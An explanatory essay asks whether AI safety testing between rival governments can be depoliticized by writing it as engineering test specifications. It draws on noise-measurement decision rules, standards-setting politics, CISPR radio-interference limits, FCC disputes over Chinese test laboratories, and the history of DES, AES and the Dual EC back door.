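# Can AI safety evaluation be depoliticized by writing it as engineering test specifications?

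## What it means to turn a safety requirement into a test specification

AI safety evaluation means testing whether AI systems could cause serious harm, either by accident or because someone uses them to cause it. Companies test their own models, and several governments run testing bodies, including the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Testers may give a model exam questions or practical tasks, or use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully.

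Governments agree that AI should be safe but disagree about what that means. One government may count politically forbidden speech as a danger, another may include discrimination in hiring, and a third may count little beyond help with weapons and cyberattacks. Some experts and officials hope to set that disagreement aside and agree on something narrower, a test specification, which is a written rule stating what testers measure, how they measure it, what limit applies, and how they judge the result. Engineers have long written such rules for screw threads and fire hoses.

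The hope of depoliticizing safety evaluation matters most between rivals. The United States and China, which held talks on testing AI models in 2026, each have reason to worry about the other's systems and little reason to trust what the other says about them. A shared test might give both countries results they can rely on. But it might also be one side's idea of safety presented as engineering, or an agreement that both countries sign but don't follow. Looking at what a specification contains helps show which outcome is likely, and this is easier to see with a noisy machine than with an AI model.

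### Six decisions about a noisy machine

Suppose a law requires that "this machine must not be too loud." Nobody objects to the law and nobody can test a machine against it. Someone first has to take six decisions. (The noise limits and readings below are invented.)

The drafters begin by choosing which harm to address. A loud machine can damage its operator's hearing, keep the neighbors awake, or drown out a shouted warning. A rule about hearing covers noise at the operator's ear over years of work, while a rule about sleep covers noise in the street at night. The drafters cannot use acoustics to decide whose interests come first. The test leaves out the harms they don't choose, so a machine that passes the hearing rule may still keep the neighbors awake.

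The drafters next choose the measurand, which OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an edition of the international guide JCGM 106 on judging products by measurement, defines as the "quantity intended to be measured." If the drafters chose hearing, they could measure the average sound level at the operator's ear over a shift, or the loudest peak. A press that bangs once a minute has a low average but a high peak. Both quantities are only indirect measures of hearing loss. Psychologists, who cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Noise exposure is a fairly reliable guide to hearing loss, because doctors have long records of exposure and deafness to compare. A model's score on virology questions is a much less reliable guide to how much it would help a real attacker.

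The third decision is the procedure, which covers where the microphone stands, how fast the machine runs, what load it carries, and how many times the tester repeats the run. These details can affect the result more than the machine's engineering does. In the open air, moving the microphone from one meter to two lowers the reading for a small source by about six decibels. A manufacturer who knows the procedure can also design a machine that is quiet at the test speed but loud at the speed customers use. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people gain by meeting it.

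Then the drafters need a limit, the value that separates a pass from a fail. Suppose they choose 85 decibels. Better research could show how many workers lose their hearing at 85 and how many at 80, but not how many such losses are acceptable. JCGM 106 calls choices of limits "business or policy decisions," places the general treatment of such decisions outside its scope, and takes the limits as given.

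The fifth decision is how to turn an uncertain measurement into a pass or a fail. Drafters need a decision rule for this because no microphone is exact. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), published by UKAS, the British body that accredits laboratories, describes such a rule as the agreed process for using a measured value, and accounting for its uncertainty, to decide whether a product meets its specification.

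Two mistakes are possible. In a false pass, which OIML terms false acceptance, the machine passes although its true value lies over the limit. The probability of this is the "consumer's risk," since a user often pays for the mistake. In a false fail, or false rejection, a machine that meets the limit fails the test. That probability is the "producer's risk." The arithmetic is short. Let T be the upper limit, y the measured value and u the standard uncertainty, roughly the typical size of the error. If errors follow the normal bell curve and the tester knew little about the machine beforehand, the probability that the machine truly meets the limit is

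Φ((T − y) / u),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. With a limit of 85, a reading of 84 and an uncertainty of 1 decibel, this gives Φ(1), or 84 percent. There remains a 16 percent chance that the machine is too loud. Whether it passes depends on the rule.

| Decision rule | Passes at a reading of | Machine reading 84 | Machine reading 86 | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
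| Guarded acceptance | 83 or less | fails | fails | the manufacturer |
| Simple acceptance | 85 or less | passes | fails | both |
| Guarded rejection | 87 or less | passes | passes | the operator |

The limit stays at 85 in every row. Guarded acceptance sets the passing mark inside the limit by a margin called the guard band, here twice the uncertainty, so any machine that passes has at most a 2.3 percent chance of being over the limit. Simple acceptance, also known as shared risk, uses no margin, so a machine that reads exactly 85 has an even chance of being over. Guarded rejection requires clear evidence of a violation before anyone is penalized. In OIML's example, a police radar has an uncertainty of 2 percent, and the police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, so they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. This protects nearly all innocent drivers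 but lets some speeders go.

Moving the pass mark makes either false passes or false failures rarer and the other more common. Only a better measurement reduces both. A pass mark is therefore not enough by itself. UKAS holds that simple acceptance criteria cannot on their own define a valid decision rule, and inspectors of measuring instruments have used simple acceptance together with a cap on the uncertainty, set at one third of the largest error they permit. Without such a cap, a careless laboratory could pass almost anything near the pass mark. Likewise, someone has to decide whether an unclear result counts as above or below a dangerous capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

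The guide's method applies only to a property that a single number can describe and that has, for practical purposes, one true value. Noise meets these conditions, but AI often does not. The method also leaves out what reliability engineers call completeness uncertainty, which comes from risks that nobody analyzed. A guard band can therefore allow for an imprecise microphone but not for a harm that the drafters left out at the start.

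Last, the drafters decide who does the testing and whose results are accepted. Checking that a product meets a specification is called conformity assessment. The manufacturer may test its own machine and sign a declaration, or an independent laboratory or a state inspector may do the testing. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one state accepts another's test results or approvals. For machines this need not require much trust, because a suspicious importer can buy one and measure it again. The same is true of an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the model stays on the company's servers, a foreign tester may be unable to confirm that the company tested the version it runs.

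### What depoliticization moves

Once the law's vague phrase has become a page of numbers, people who used to argue about whether workers or factory owners should come first discuss where to put the microphones instead. Political scientists call this change depoliticization. Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, treat it as a set of tactics politicians use to distance themselves from a decision that remains political. Politicians can hand the decision to an arm's-length body, bind themselves to an explicit rule, or persuade the public that there is no choice to make. A noise specification can involve all three tactics, since a committee writes it, a numerical limit determines the outcome of each case, and officials tell the neighbors that the machine "meets the standard."

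Other scholars put more weight on what the public loses. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, describes a literature in which governments escape blame for unpopular policies by moving authority to places that voters can see and control less. Policy & Politics' *Rethinking Depoliticisation* defines depoliticization more broadly, as a narrowing of democratic politics that constrains choice over matters of public concern. On all these accounts, depoliticization moves a decision from open political dispute to experts, rules or procedures. The decision may still contain a value choice, as the 85-decibel figure does.

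Much of this work concerns governments and their own citizens; the early studies looked at economic policy in Britain. A parliament that regrets a domestic noise limit can change the law, but a state that regrets a limit agreed with a rival must persuade the other side to reopen it, or leave the agreement. This makes a value choice hidden in an international limit harder to revisit, which is a disadvantage if the choice was bad, but much of the attraction if both governments want the dispute to stay closed.

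### Experts, numbers and power

The best-known case for optimism rests on experts. In *Introduction*, which opened a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, Peter Haas (1992) argued that governments facing technical problems often do not know where their own interests lie, so they turn to specialists. If specialists in several countries see the problem alike, their governments may come to want compatible things. Haas called such a network of specialists an epistemic community. Its members share beliefs about causes, criteria for judging evidence, a practical project, and a set of values. In the same issue, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, tested the idea on a hard case, nuclear arms control, and found that an American expert community had played a key role in creating a shared international understanding of it. Adler also found that this community consisted of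 several factions with some common ground against their rivals, so experts may not need to agree about everything.

For AI testing, the difficult item on Haas's list is shared values. American and Chinese researchers could well agree on how to measure a model's skill at finding software flaws and on what would count as good evidence. That would settle the procedure and perhaps the measurand, but not which harms belong in the test. Haas also acknowledged that how far states follow experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power. G. John Ikenberry's study of economists after the Second World War, which Haas cites as a limiting case, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict.

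*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, gives a different reason for hope. Porter argues that people turn to numbers when they do not trust one another's judgment. Strict rules of calculation leave an official little room for favoritism, so a stranger who would dismiss the official's opinion may accept the official's figure. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed its cost-benefit methods partly under attack from railroads, utilities and rival agencies. Rival governments also distrust one another's judgment, and they might accept the result of a fixed test procedure where they would reject an expert's assurance. But the procedure removes only the need to trust the official's judgment. Each government must still believe that the tester took the reading honestly and on the right machine, so it still matters who runs the test.

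Skeptics start by asking who gains. Stephen Krasner studied broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite sensing in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). States usually saw that cooperation would benefit them, but they disagreed over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, meaning the set of deals in which neither side can gain unless the other loses. Krasner explained the outcomes by the states' interests and relative power. Common rules emerged for the spectrum and for telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, and those rules changed as power shifted. No common rules formed where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting.

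*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) criticizes a view closer to the engineers' own, which it takes from the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli. On this view, writing a standard is a scientific search for the best solution to a defined problem, and trained people with the same data will find the same answer. Büthe and Mattli reason that, if this were true, firms in different countries should have much the same experience of international standards. Their 2001–2002 survey of firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain received 1,385 responses. Large majorities on both sides of the Atlantic expected standard-setting to become more international, but 93 percent of the European firms thought standards should be international first and foremost, compared with 52 percent of the American firms. American firms also reported more often than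 European firms that the first draft of a new international standard differed from what they already did.

Power as Krasner understood it does not explain this well, since the United States and Europe were about evenly matched. Büthe and Mattli instead point to how each side organizes its standards bodies. Most international product standards come from two private bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where each country has one member and the main choices are made early. European countries usually have a single national standards body, which learns of new projects early enough to act and presents one position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies that guard information as a commercial asset. In finance, by contrast, American interests tend to prevail because American institutions fit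 the international accounting body better, the two report in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a summary of their book in The Regulatory Review. They call the whole process political, with "the politics … conducted in technical language." A later study of ISO, *The Politics of International Standardization*, also finds political, economic and strategic factors behind its work.

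Standards committees use technical language partly because their procedures require it. ISO and IEC define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and opposition counts only if a member gives a technical reason for it. Committees can overrule other objections, and Büthe and Mattli report that they have done so. A delegate who thinks that a noise rule protects the wrong people therefore has to raise a technical objection instead, such as a problem with the microphone. This requirement prevents a good deal of posturing, but it also leads people to disguise their interests. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese consumer safety association adopted design requirements that no foreign ski met, on the stated ground that Japanese snow was different.

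The survey is old and included no Chinese firms, so it cannot show how China or the United States would fare in writing AI tests. But it is evidence against the belief that no participant has an advantage in technical committees.

### Two games

Optimists and skeptics often have different problems in mind, which game theory can distinguish. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) separates standards that solve a coordination problem from standards that deal with a prisoner's dilemma. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The sizes of the payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

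In the first game, both states gain from using any common test, but each prefers its own, which suits its laboratories and companies. The state that adopts the other's test has to pay to adapt.

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's test | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's test | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose there is no agreement and each state picks its own test three times in five, the odds at which neither can do better by changing its own odds. They then fail to match 52 percent of the time, and each averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by agreeing to the other's test. A written specification avoids this by naming one test. Once both states adopt it, the agreement needs no enforcement, because a state that left alone would turn its 3 or 2 into a 0. But the specification cannot decide which state gets the 3. That is influenced by the power Krasner describes and the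 organization Büthe and Mattli describe. Electrical plugs show how hard such a question can be to settle. A common plug would remove a barrier to trade and give some countries safer sockets, but many countries would have to replace every outlet they have, and most still keep their own plugs.

In the second game, the prisoner's dilemma, two states promise to hold back, for instance by not building AI systems above some level of danger, but each would gain by secretly breaking the promise.

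| | B keeps the agreement | B secretly breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A secretly breaks it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 2 by keeping it and 3 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by cheating. A does better by cheating in both cases, and so does B, so both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 2. A better-written test does not change these numbers. Changing them requires a penalty for cheating. Suppose B detects a breach with probability q and can then impose a loss of L on A. Cheating now brings A an average of 3 − qL if B keeps the agreement and 1 − qL if B cheats, compared with 2 and 0 for keeping it, so A does better by keeping it once qL is greater than 1. A specification helps raise q by defining a breach, which the parties must do before anyone can establish that one occurred. But if the breach takes place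 in a data center that no foreign inspector may enter, q stays close to zero however exact the definition is. L comes from sanctions or retaliation, which no test procedure supplies.

Real negotiations usually contain both games. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that it is a mistake to ask which one states are playing, because they must first bargain over which agreement to have and then enforce it. Fearon also warned that no two-by-two table captures the bargaining, in which states make offers, bluff about their minimum terms and wait for the other side to tire. States that expect to deal with one another for a long time can enforce an agreement by threatening to retaliate, as when each side leaves the other's spy satellites alone for fear of losing its own. But the longer they expect an agreement to last, the more its exact terms matter,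 and the longer each may hold out for better ones.

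## Radio interference limits for electrical equipment

Electric motors, car ignitions and computers give off radio waves as a by-product, and those waves can drown out a nearby radio. Equipment has electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) if it neither disturbs other equipment in this way nor fails when other equipment disturbs it. Someone whose vacuum cleaner causes interference may never notice, because the crackle comes out of the neighbor's radio. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to pay for filters unless a rule makes them.

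Many listeners complained of interference soon after AM broadcasting began in 1922, according to *Experience with the RMS-Average detector* (Medler, 2008). Nobody could measure interference yet, so the first standards only told engineers how to suppress it. Once countries set their own limits, a motor that was legal in one could fail the test in another. *The early history of radio interference* (Jackson, 1987) traces the first international committee on the subject to both the need to protect listeners and the fear that differing rules would block trade.

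### CISPR before and during the Cold War

That committee was CISPR, the International Special Committee on Radio Interference, and many countries now base their own rules on its standards. *History of CISPR*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine* by two engineers who held senior posts in the committee, dates the plan for it to a 1933 conference in Paris. Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany and Britain sent representatives to the first meeting in June 1934. The broadcasters' union and associations of electricity producers and railways also attended, so the meeting included both those who wanted less interference and some of those who would have to pay to reduce it. The members set up one subcommittee on limits and another on measuring methods. Jackson found that they agreed on basic methods fairly quickly but took longer over the limits, which determine how much manufacturers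 must spend and how much noise listeners must put up with.

Laboratories that agreed on a method still got different results. By 1939 CISPR had twelve copies of a measuring receiver designed in Belgium, but when laboratories in different countries measured a standard motor, their results varied disappointingly widely. Half a century later, engineers were still trying to reduce the variation by adding checks on test sites and describing the setup more precisely, and CISPR published its standard on measurement uncertainty only in 2002. AI testers who find that two laboratories get different scores from the same model are at roughly the stage CISPR had reached in 1939.

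CISPR resumed work in 1946 with a strong American delegation, and the Soviet Union took part from 1956. In 1970 the committee met in Leningrad and approved a recommendation on what a CISPR limit means. An authority could approve a type of product after measuring a single sample, but the manufacturer had to show statistically that the production run complied. CISPR usually requires 80 percent confidence that at least 80 percent of the appliances meet the limit, so up to one in five may exceed it.

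At the time of the Leningrad meeting, Soviet transmitters were deliberately jamming Western radio stations. This did not disrupt CISPR's work, because the committee dealt only with equipment that interferes by accident, such as refrigerators. The radio committee of what is now the International Telecommunication Union handled interference between transmitters, so CISPR's engineers never had to consider the most political kind. Governments could agree on AI tests in the same way, by covering accidents and leaving out whatever governments do on purpose, but the agreement would then not cover some of the conduct they fear most.

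CISPR also had an easier problem than arms controllers did. It was close to a pure coordination problem, because a state that secretly allowed appliances to emit too much interference would mostly disrupt radio reception within its own borders.

Even so, the members had to give up established measurement practices. For household appliances at frequencies up to 300 megahertz (MHz), some countries measured the field at an open site while others measured current or voltage at the appliance. They eventually agreed to use a clamp around the power cord, a method proposed by the working group's Swiss chairman, Meyer de Stadelhofen.

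### How a listener's annoyance became a circuit

Before it could set any limit, CISPR had to decide how much worse a steady crackle is than an occasional pop of the same strength. That depends on the person listening, so it can't be derived from physics. The committee adopted the quasi-peak detector, a circuit in the measuring receiver that gives pulses more weight the more often they come. Medler calls it "a simulation of the radio receiver plus the listener."

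To measure interference in the AM bands, the tester tunes the receiver to one frequency, and the receiver lets through a band 9 kilohertz wide, about the width of an AM channel. Each spark in the motor reaches the detector as a short pulse and charges a capacitor, a component that stores electricity. The capacitor charges quickly and drains slowly. Its time constant, the time it takes to complete about 63 percent of the change, is 1 millisecond for charging and 160 milliseconds for draining. A meter, or software that imitates one, then shows the stored voltage.

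If the motor sparks 100 times a second, the capacitor keeps e^(−10/160), or 94 percent, of its voltage in the 10 milliseconds between sparks, so each spark adds to what the last one left. At one spark a second, the capacitor keeps only 0.2 percent. Under CISPR's specification, pulses that come once a second must be 22.5 decibels stronger, or about 13 times the voltage, to give the same reading as pulses that come 100 times a second.

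Thermostats in irons and refrigerators produce clicks even less often, and CISPR relaxes the limit itself for them. An appliance that clicks three times a minute may exceed the usual limit by 20 decibels. Both rules contain a judgment about how much annoyance people should tolerate from their neighbors, but a technician can apply them without making that judgment again.

The circuit was a reasonable model of someone listening to AM radio in the 1930s. A digital receiver, however, corrects small errors, so the user hears nothing wrong until the errors become too frequent to correct, and then the sound breaks up or the call drops. The relevant measure is therefore the amount of interference that pushes the share of wrong bits past that point, which engineers can find without asking listeners to rate their annoyance. They tested mobile phones, digital television and other services by adjusting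 the interference at each pulse rate until it caused the same share of errors. The results did not match the old weighting.

In 2007 CISPR's members voted unanimously to add the RMS-average detector, a new circuit that fits these results better. It measures the root mean square of the interference, an average that reflects its power, over short stretches of time and then averages those values. Its designers still had to choose how long the stretches should be in each frequency band, which Medler describes as a compromise because no setting protects every radio service equally well.

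A decibel limit means little unless the specification also names the detector, the circuit that produces the reading, because changing the detector can matter as much as changing the limit. Medler, who worked for a manufacturer of test receivers, reports comparisons made in 2006 and 2007 by laboratories in Europe, the United States and Japan. For irregular noise that seven consumer electronic devices sent back into the power supply, the old detector read 8.6 decibels higher than the new one on average, and as much as 14.1 higher. For steady tones, the average gap was only 2 decibels. Medler therefore proposed lowering the limit for noise on the power supply by 6 decibels when the tester uses the new detector.

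CISPR had known for decades that the quasi-peak detector might not be the best choice. A note in its 1972 standard acknowledged that a root-mean-square meter might be more accurate, but the committee kept the quasi-peak detector, mainly for continuity, because manufacturers had designed products around it and laboratories had bought the receivers. If rival governments ever agree on an AI test, they will probably find it even harder to replace once it is outdated, because either side could use the revision to renegotiate the whole agreement.

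Manufacturers have also learned to design equipment that lowers the test receiver's reading. Many computers vary the speed of their internal clock slightly, which spreads the emissions over a wider range of frequencies. Less of the energy then falls within the receiver's narrow band at any moment, so the reading drops, although the computer emits about as much energy as before. This helps a radio that uses a similarly narrow channel, but it may do little for one that uses a wide channel.

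### Two limits half a decibel apart

Limits that look different can be nearly the same when they are set at different distances. CISPR's limit for equipment used in homes is 30 dBµV/m at 10 meters, for frequencies from 30 to 230 MHz. The unit expresses field strength in decibels relative to one microvolt per meter, and an increase of 20 decibels means a tenfold increase in field strength. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, allows 40 dBµV/m at 3 meters from 30 to 88 MHz.

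In open space, field strength falls in proportion to distance, so moving the antenna from 10 meters to 3 raises the reading by

20 × log₁₀(10 / 3) ≈ 10.5 decibels.

Converted to 3 meters, the CISPR limit is 40.5 dBµV/m, half a decibel above the American one, or about 105 microvolts per meter against 100. The same conversion works for the other bands, using the CISPR limit of 37 dBµV/m above 230 MHz.

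| Frequency | CISPR limit, converted to 3 m | US limit at 3 m | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–88 MHz | 40.5 | 40.0 | US, by 0.5 |
| 88–216 MHz | 40.5 | 43.5 | CISPR, by 3.0 |
| 216–230 MHz | 40.5 | 46.0 | CISPR, by 5.5 |
| 230–960 MHz | 47.5 | 46.0 | US, by 1.5 |

The conversion is approximate because the ground reflects part of the signal and because the waves at 30 MHz are 10 meters long, so an antenna 3 meters away is too close for the simple formula to hold exactly. Half a decibel is also far smaller than the roughly 6 decibels of uncertainty CISPR allows a laboratory in this kind of measurement. A laboratory compares its reading directly with the limit unless its uncertainty exceeds that allowance, in which case it first adds the excess to the reading.

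A company that wants to sell in both markets can design for the lower limit in each band. The FCC's rules also let makers of digital equipment meet the CISPR limits instead of the American ones. The two sides therefore got most of the benefit of a common limit while keeping their own.

### The dispute over power lines

The same conversion from one distance to another was disputed in court when companies began to send internet data through electrical wiring. Power-line communication uses the same frequencies as shortwave broadcasters and amateur radio operators, and the wires, which were not designed for such signals, act as antennas. A filter can remove a motor's interference without affecting how the motor runs, but a power-line system's interference comes from the data signal itself, so a strict enough limit would make the product unworkable.

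CISPR worked on the problem through the 2000s, but its members could not agree on limits. In 2013 CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, adopted its own standard for home adapters. It requires adapters to leave gaps at amateur and aviation frequencies, and to detect broadcast stations and avoid their frequencies. CENELEC thus settled much of the dispute by deciding which radio users to protect at which frequencies, a more openly political choice than a single limit would have been.

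In the United States, the FCC adopted rules for internet service over power lines in 2004. The limit applied at 30 meters, but testers often measure at shorter distances, so the rules included a conversion factor. The FCC assumed that the field falls by 40 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. The American Radio Relay League, the national association of radio amateurs, argued that the true figure near power lines was closer to 20.

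The FCC assumes that the field falls by 40 decibels between 3 and 30 meters, so a system measured at 3 meters may read 40 decibels above the 30-meter limit and still pass. If the field actually falls by only 20 decibels over that distance, it will be 20 decibels over the limit at 30 meters, or ten times the permitted field strength.

The amateurs sued, and in 2008 a federal appeals court sent the rule back, finding that the FCC had not given a reasoned explanation for its 40-decibel factor and had withheld parts of the staff studies it relied on. In 2011 the FCC kept the factor but made some changes to the surrounding rules. People who disagreed about whether internet service should come before amateur radio had spent seven years arguing about how fast a field weakens. The technical form did help the amateurs in one respect, because the FCC had to defend a specific number with evidence a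 court could examine.

### Whose laboratory counts

Countries can keep different limits and still accept each other's measurements. The United States and the European Community signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covers EMC among other fields, so manufacturers don't have to ship samples across the Atlantic for testing. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) lists eight such agreements in which the agency takes part. Some cover only test results, while others also cover product approvals. All eight let the United States challenge a foreign certification body's competence.

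China has no such agreement with the United States. The FCC says that until 2015 it accepted tests only from laboratories in the United States or in countries that had an agreement. It then began accepting tests from laboratories elsewhere if an accreditation body it recognized had found them competent, and American accreditation bodies approved many in China. According to *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026), laboratories in China tested more than 82 percent of the new devices approved for sale in the United States in 2025. Laboratories in the United States tested about 4 percent.

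In May 2025 the FCC adopted a rule against recognizing any laboratory in which a "prohibited entity" holds 10 percent or more. The term includes the Chinese government, which the US Commerce Department has designated a foreign adversary. By April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to obtain it on these grounds.

One of them was CTTL in Beijing, part of a research institute under China's industry ministry. Its tests had contributed to thousands of approvals since 2007. The laboratory complained that the FCC's action was political and "unsupported by any evidence relating to quality or technical competence." In its *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), the FCC relied on CTTL's confirmation that the Chinese state owned it, which was sufficient grounds under the rule. The FCC did not claim to have found a bad measurement.

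The FCC applied the same rule to a much smaller stake on November 13, 2026, when it withdrew recognition from a Shenzhen laboratory of the Swiss testing company SGS. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-owned company holds 15 percent of the venture. SGS Shenzhen had argued in its *Response of SGS-CSTC Standards Technical Services Co., Ltd. (Shenzhen)* that the state company neither controlled testing nor had access to the laboratory's systems, and that the Swiss side appointed seven of the ten directors. The FCC answered that 15 percent was above the threshold.

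The FCC's main concerns are what laboratories learn about the products they test and whom the laboratories answer to. *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) reports that laboratories often receive products months before they go on sale, and that FCC chairman Brendan Carr has warned that they could steal designs or let insecure equipment into the country. The agency also says that it can compel answers from a company in the United States more easily than from one in China. A better measuring receiver would not address either concern, because a laboratory can measure a phone accurately and still pass its design to a competitor. Testers who examine an unreleased AI model could raise the same fear, and a copied model might be worth far more than a copied phone.

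Some laboratories have also given the FCC reason to doubt their results. In June 2026 it opened a case against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Guangdong, after FCC staff noticed identical test data in reports on different products. The laboratory did not dispute the finding, identified more duplicates, and blamed poor review procedures. The FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) tentatively counts 33 incorrect or falsified reports. An American accreditation body had accredited SLG-CPC under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence, but this did not prevent the problem. In July the FCC opened a second case over false results, against Shenzhen STS. In both cases it relied on rules about honest reporting and did not need to consider who owned the laboratory.

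On October 29, 2026, the FCC voted unanimously to go further and stop recognizing any laboratory in China or in any other country that does not give American laboratories equal treatment. The ban takes effect on December 1, 2028, and will cover even privately owned laboratories with clean records. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) reports the reply China's Commerce Ministry gave the next day, which was that it had repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement and the United States had responded negatively. The ministry also accused Washington of trying to move the testing business to the United States. The FCC does say it wants more testing done domestically, and some of the companies that urged it to favor domestic laboratories run such laboratories.

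Security, reciprocity and commercial interest all favor excluding Chinese laboratories, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An agreement with China might resolve the complaint about reciprocity, but the FCC would still have its rule against state-owned laboratories. The test method has not changed. After 2028, a laboratory in Shenzhen and one in Ohio could follow the same procedure and get the same reading from the same phone, but the FCC would accept only the Ohio laboratory's result.

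## Cryptographic standards and mistrust of their authors

The FCC distrusts Chinese laboratories partly because it cannot watch them at work. Cryptographers hardly have this problem. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and an encryption standard consists of arithmetic that anyone can repeat. The drafters publish sample inputs with the correct outputs, and programmers anywhere can run their own software on them. The software fails if a single bit of its output differs. The result has no measurement uncertainty, so nobody has to decide whom a borderline result should favor. Designers can also publish the method with little loss of security, because they assume that an enemy will learn it anyway and rely on keeping only the key secret.

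The test establishes only that the software follows the algorithm, so an encryption standard may not be as neutral as it looks. Users want to know whether a stranger can read their messages, and no instrument measures that. Cryptographers trust an algorithm when many capable people have tried for years to break it and failed. An agency that knows a better attack than everyone else could write a standard that only it can break, even if every country implements it perfectly. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which has helped to write many American standards, both protects its own government's communications and intercepts those of others.

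### The secret choices in DES and the contest for AES

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, asked for an algorithm to protect unclassified government data. IBM offered one, the NSA reviewed it, and in 1977 the bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The full algorithm was public, but at the NSA's request IBM kept secret how it had designed the eight tables that DES uses to replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The key was only 56 bits long, down from 128 in an earlier IBM design. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try all 2⁵⁶ keys, about 72 quadrillion, in roughly a day.

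Critics suspected both the tables and the key length of DES, and they were right about the key length. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. Outsiders could not tell whether the tables strengthened or weakened DES until around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack that DES resisted far better than it would have with random tables. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, later disclosed that the team had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA.

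NIST chose the successor to the Data Encryption Standard publicly. In 1997 it invited designs from around the world, and the next year it accepted fifteen as candidates. The teams then attacked one another's ciphers at public conferences, so the people best able to find a weakness also had a reason to announce it. In 2000 NIST picked Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. The designers had explained their choices, and the table in Rijndael follows from a short formula, which leaves little room to hide a weakness. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for top-secret American documents.

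NIST still had to make a value judgment. Serpent, another finalist, had a larger safety margin than Rijndael but ran more slowly in software, and no theorem determines how much speed to give up for extra safety. NIST published its reasons, so people who disagreed with the choice could at least see which reasons they disputed.

### A random-number generator with a hidden key

Encryption keys are made from random numbers. A computer collects a little true randomness, and a program called a random-number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as other software needs. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however good the cipher is.

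The generator Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, keeps a secret number called its state. At each step it uses one published constant, P, to compute the next state, and another, Q, to compute the number it outputs. Both calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC* how the person who picks the constants can get around this. P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, which has its own kind of arithmetic, but the same trick works with ordinary remainders after division by 23.

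Suppose the designer publishes Q = 5, picks a secret number d = 3, and publishes P = 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. A user's generator happens to be in state 7. It gives out 5⁷, which leaves 17, and moves to a new state of 10⁷, which leaves 14. The designer sees only the 17 and raises it to the secret power: 17³ leaves 14, which is the new state. The designer can now compute the next output, 13, and all those after it. The trick works because

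(Qˢ)ᵈ = (Qᵈ)ˢ = Pˢ,

where s is the state. With numbers this small, anyone could find d by trial. In the real algorithm they have 256 bits and nobody knows how to find it. Dual EC does drop 16 bits of each output, but an attacker only has to try the 65,536 possibilities.

Bernstein, his colleagues and other researchers tested this on software that secures web connections. They did not have the designer's d, so they replaced the constants with a pair whose d they knew. With 16 processors, they broke a connection made by one RSA Security product in under three seconds, and connections made by Microsoft's software in about one to three hours.

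The NSA supplied the original constants. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the drafting committee, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, d. The committee could have generated Q so that d would be very hard for anyone to know, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and barred him from discussing it in public.

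Dual EC became an international standard before it became an American one. By 2003 an ISO committee had drafted its own standard on random numbers, which did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC and the NSA's constants. In 2005 ISO published a standard that included Dual EC. NIST followed in June 2006, although cryptographers in Norway and the Netherlands had shown that the output was not properly random.

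NIST's standard let users generate their own constants but advised against it. Under another clause, only products with the NSA's constants could get the certificate that federal buyers require, so conformity assessment pushed manufacturers toward the back door. It also missed obvious faults. For example, one certified version of OpenSSL, a free software library, failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on.

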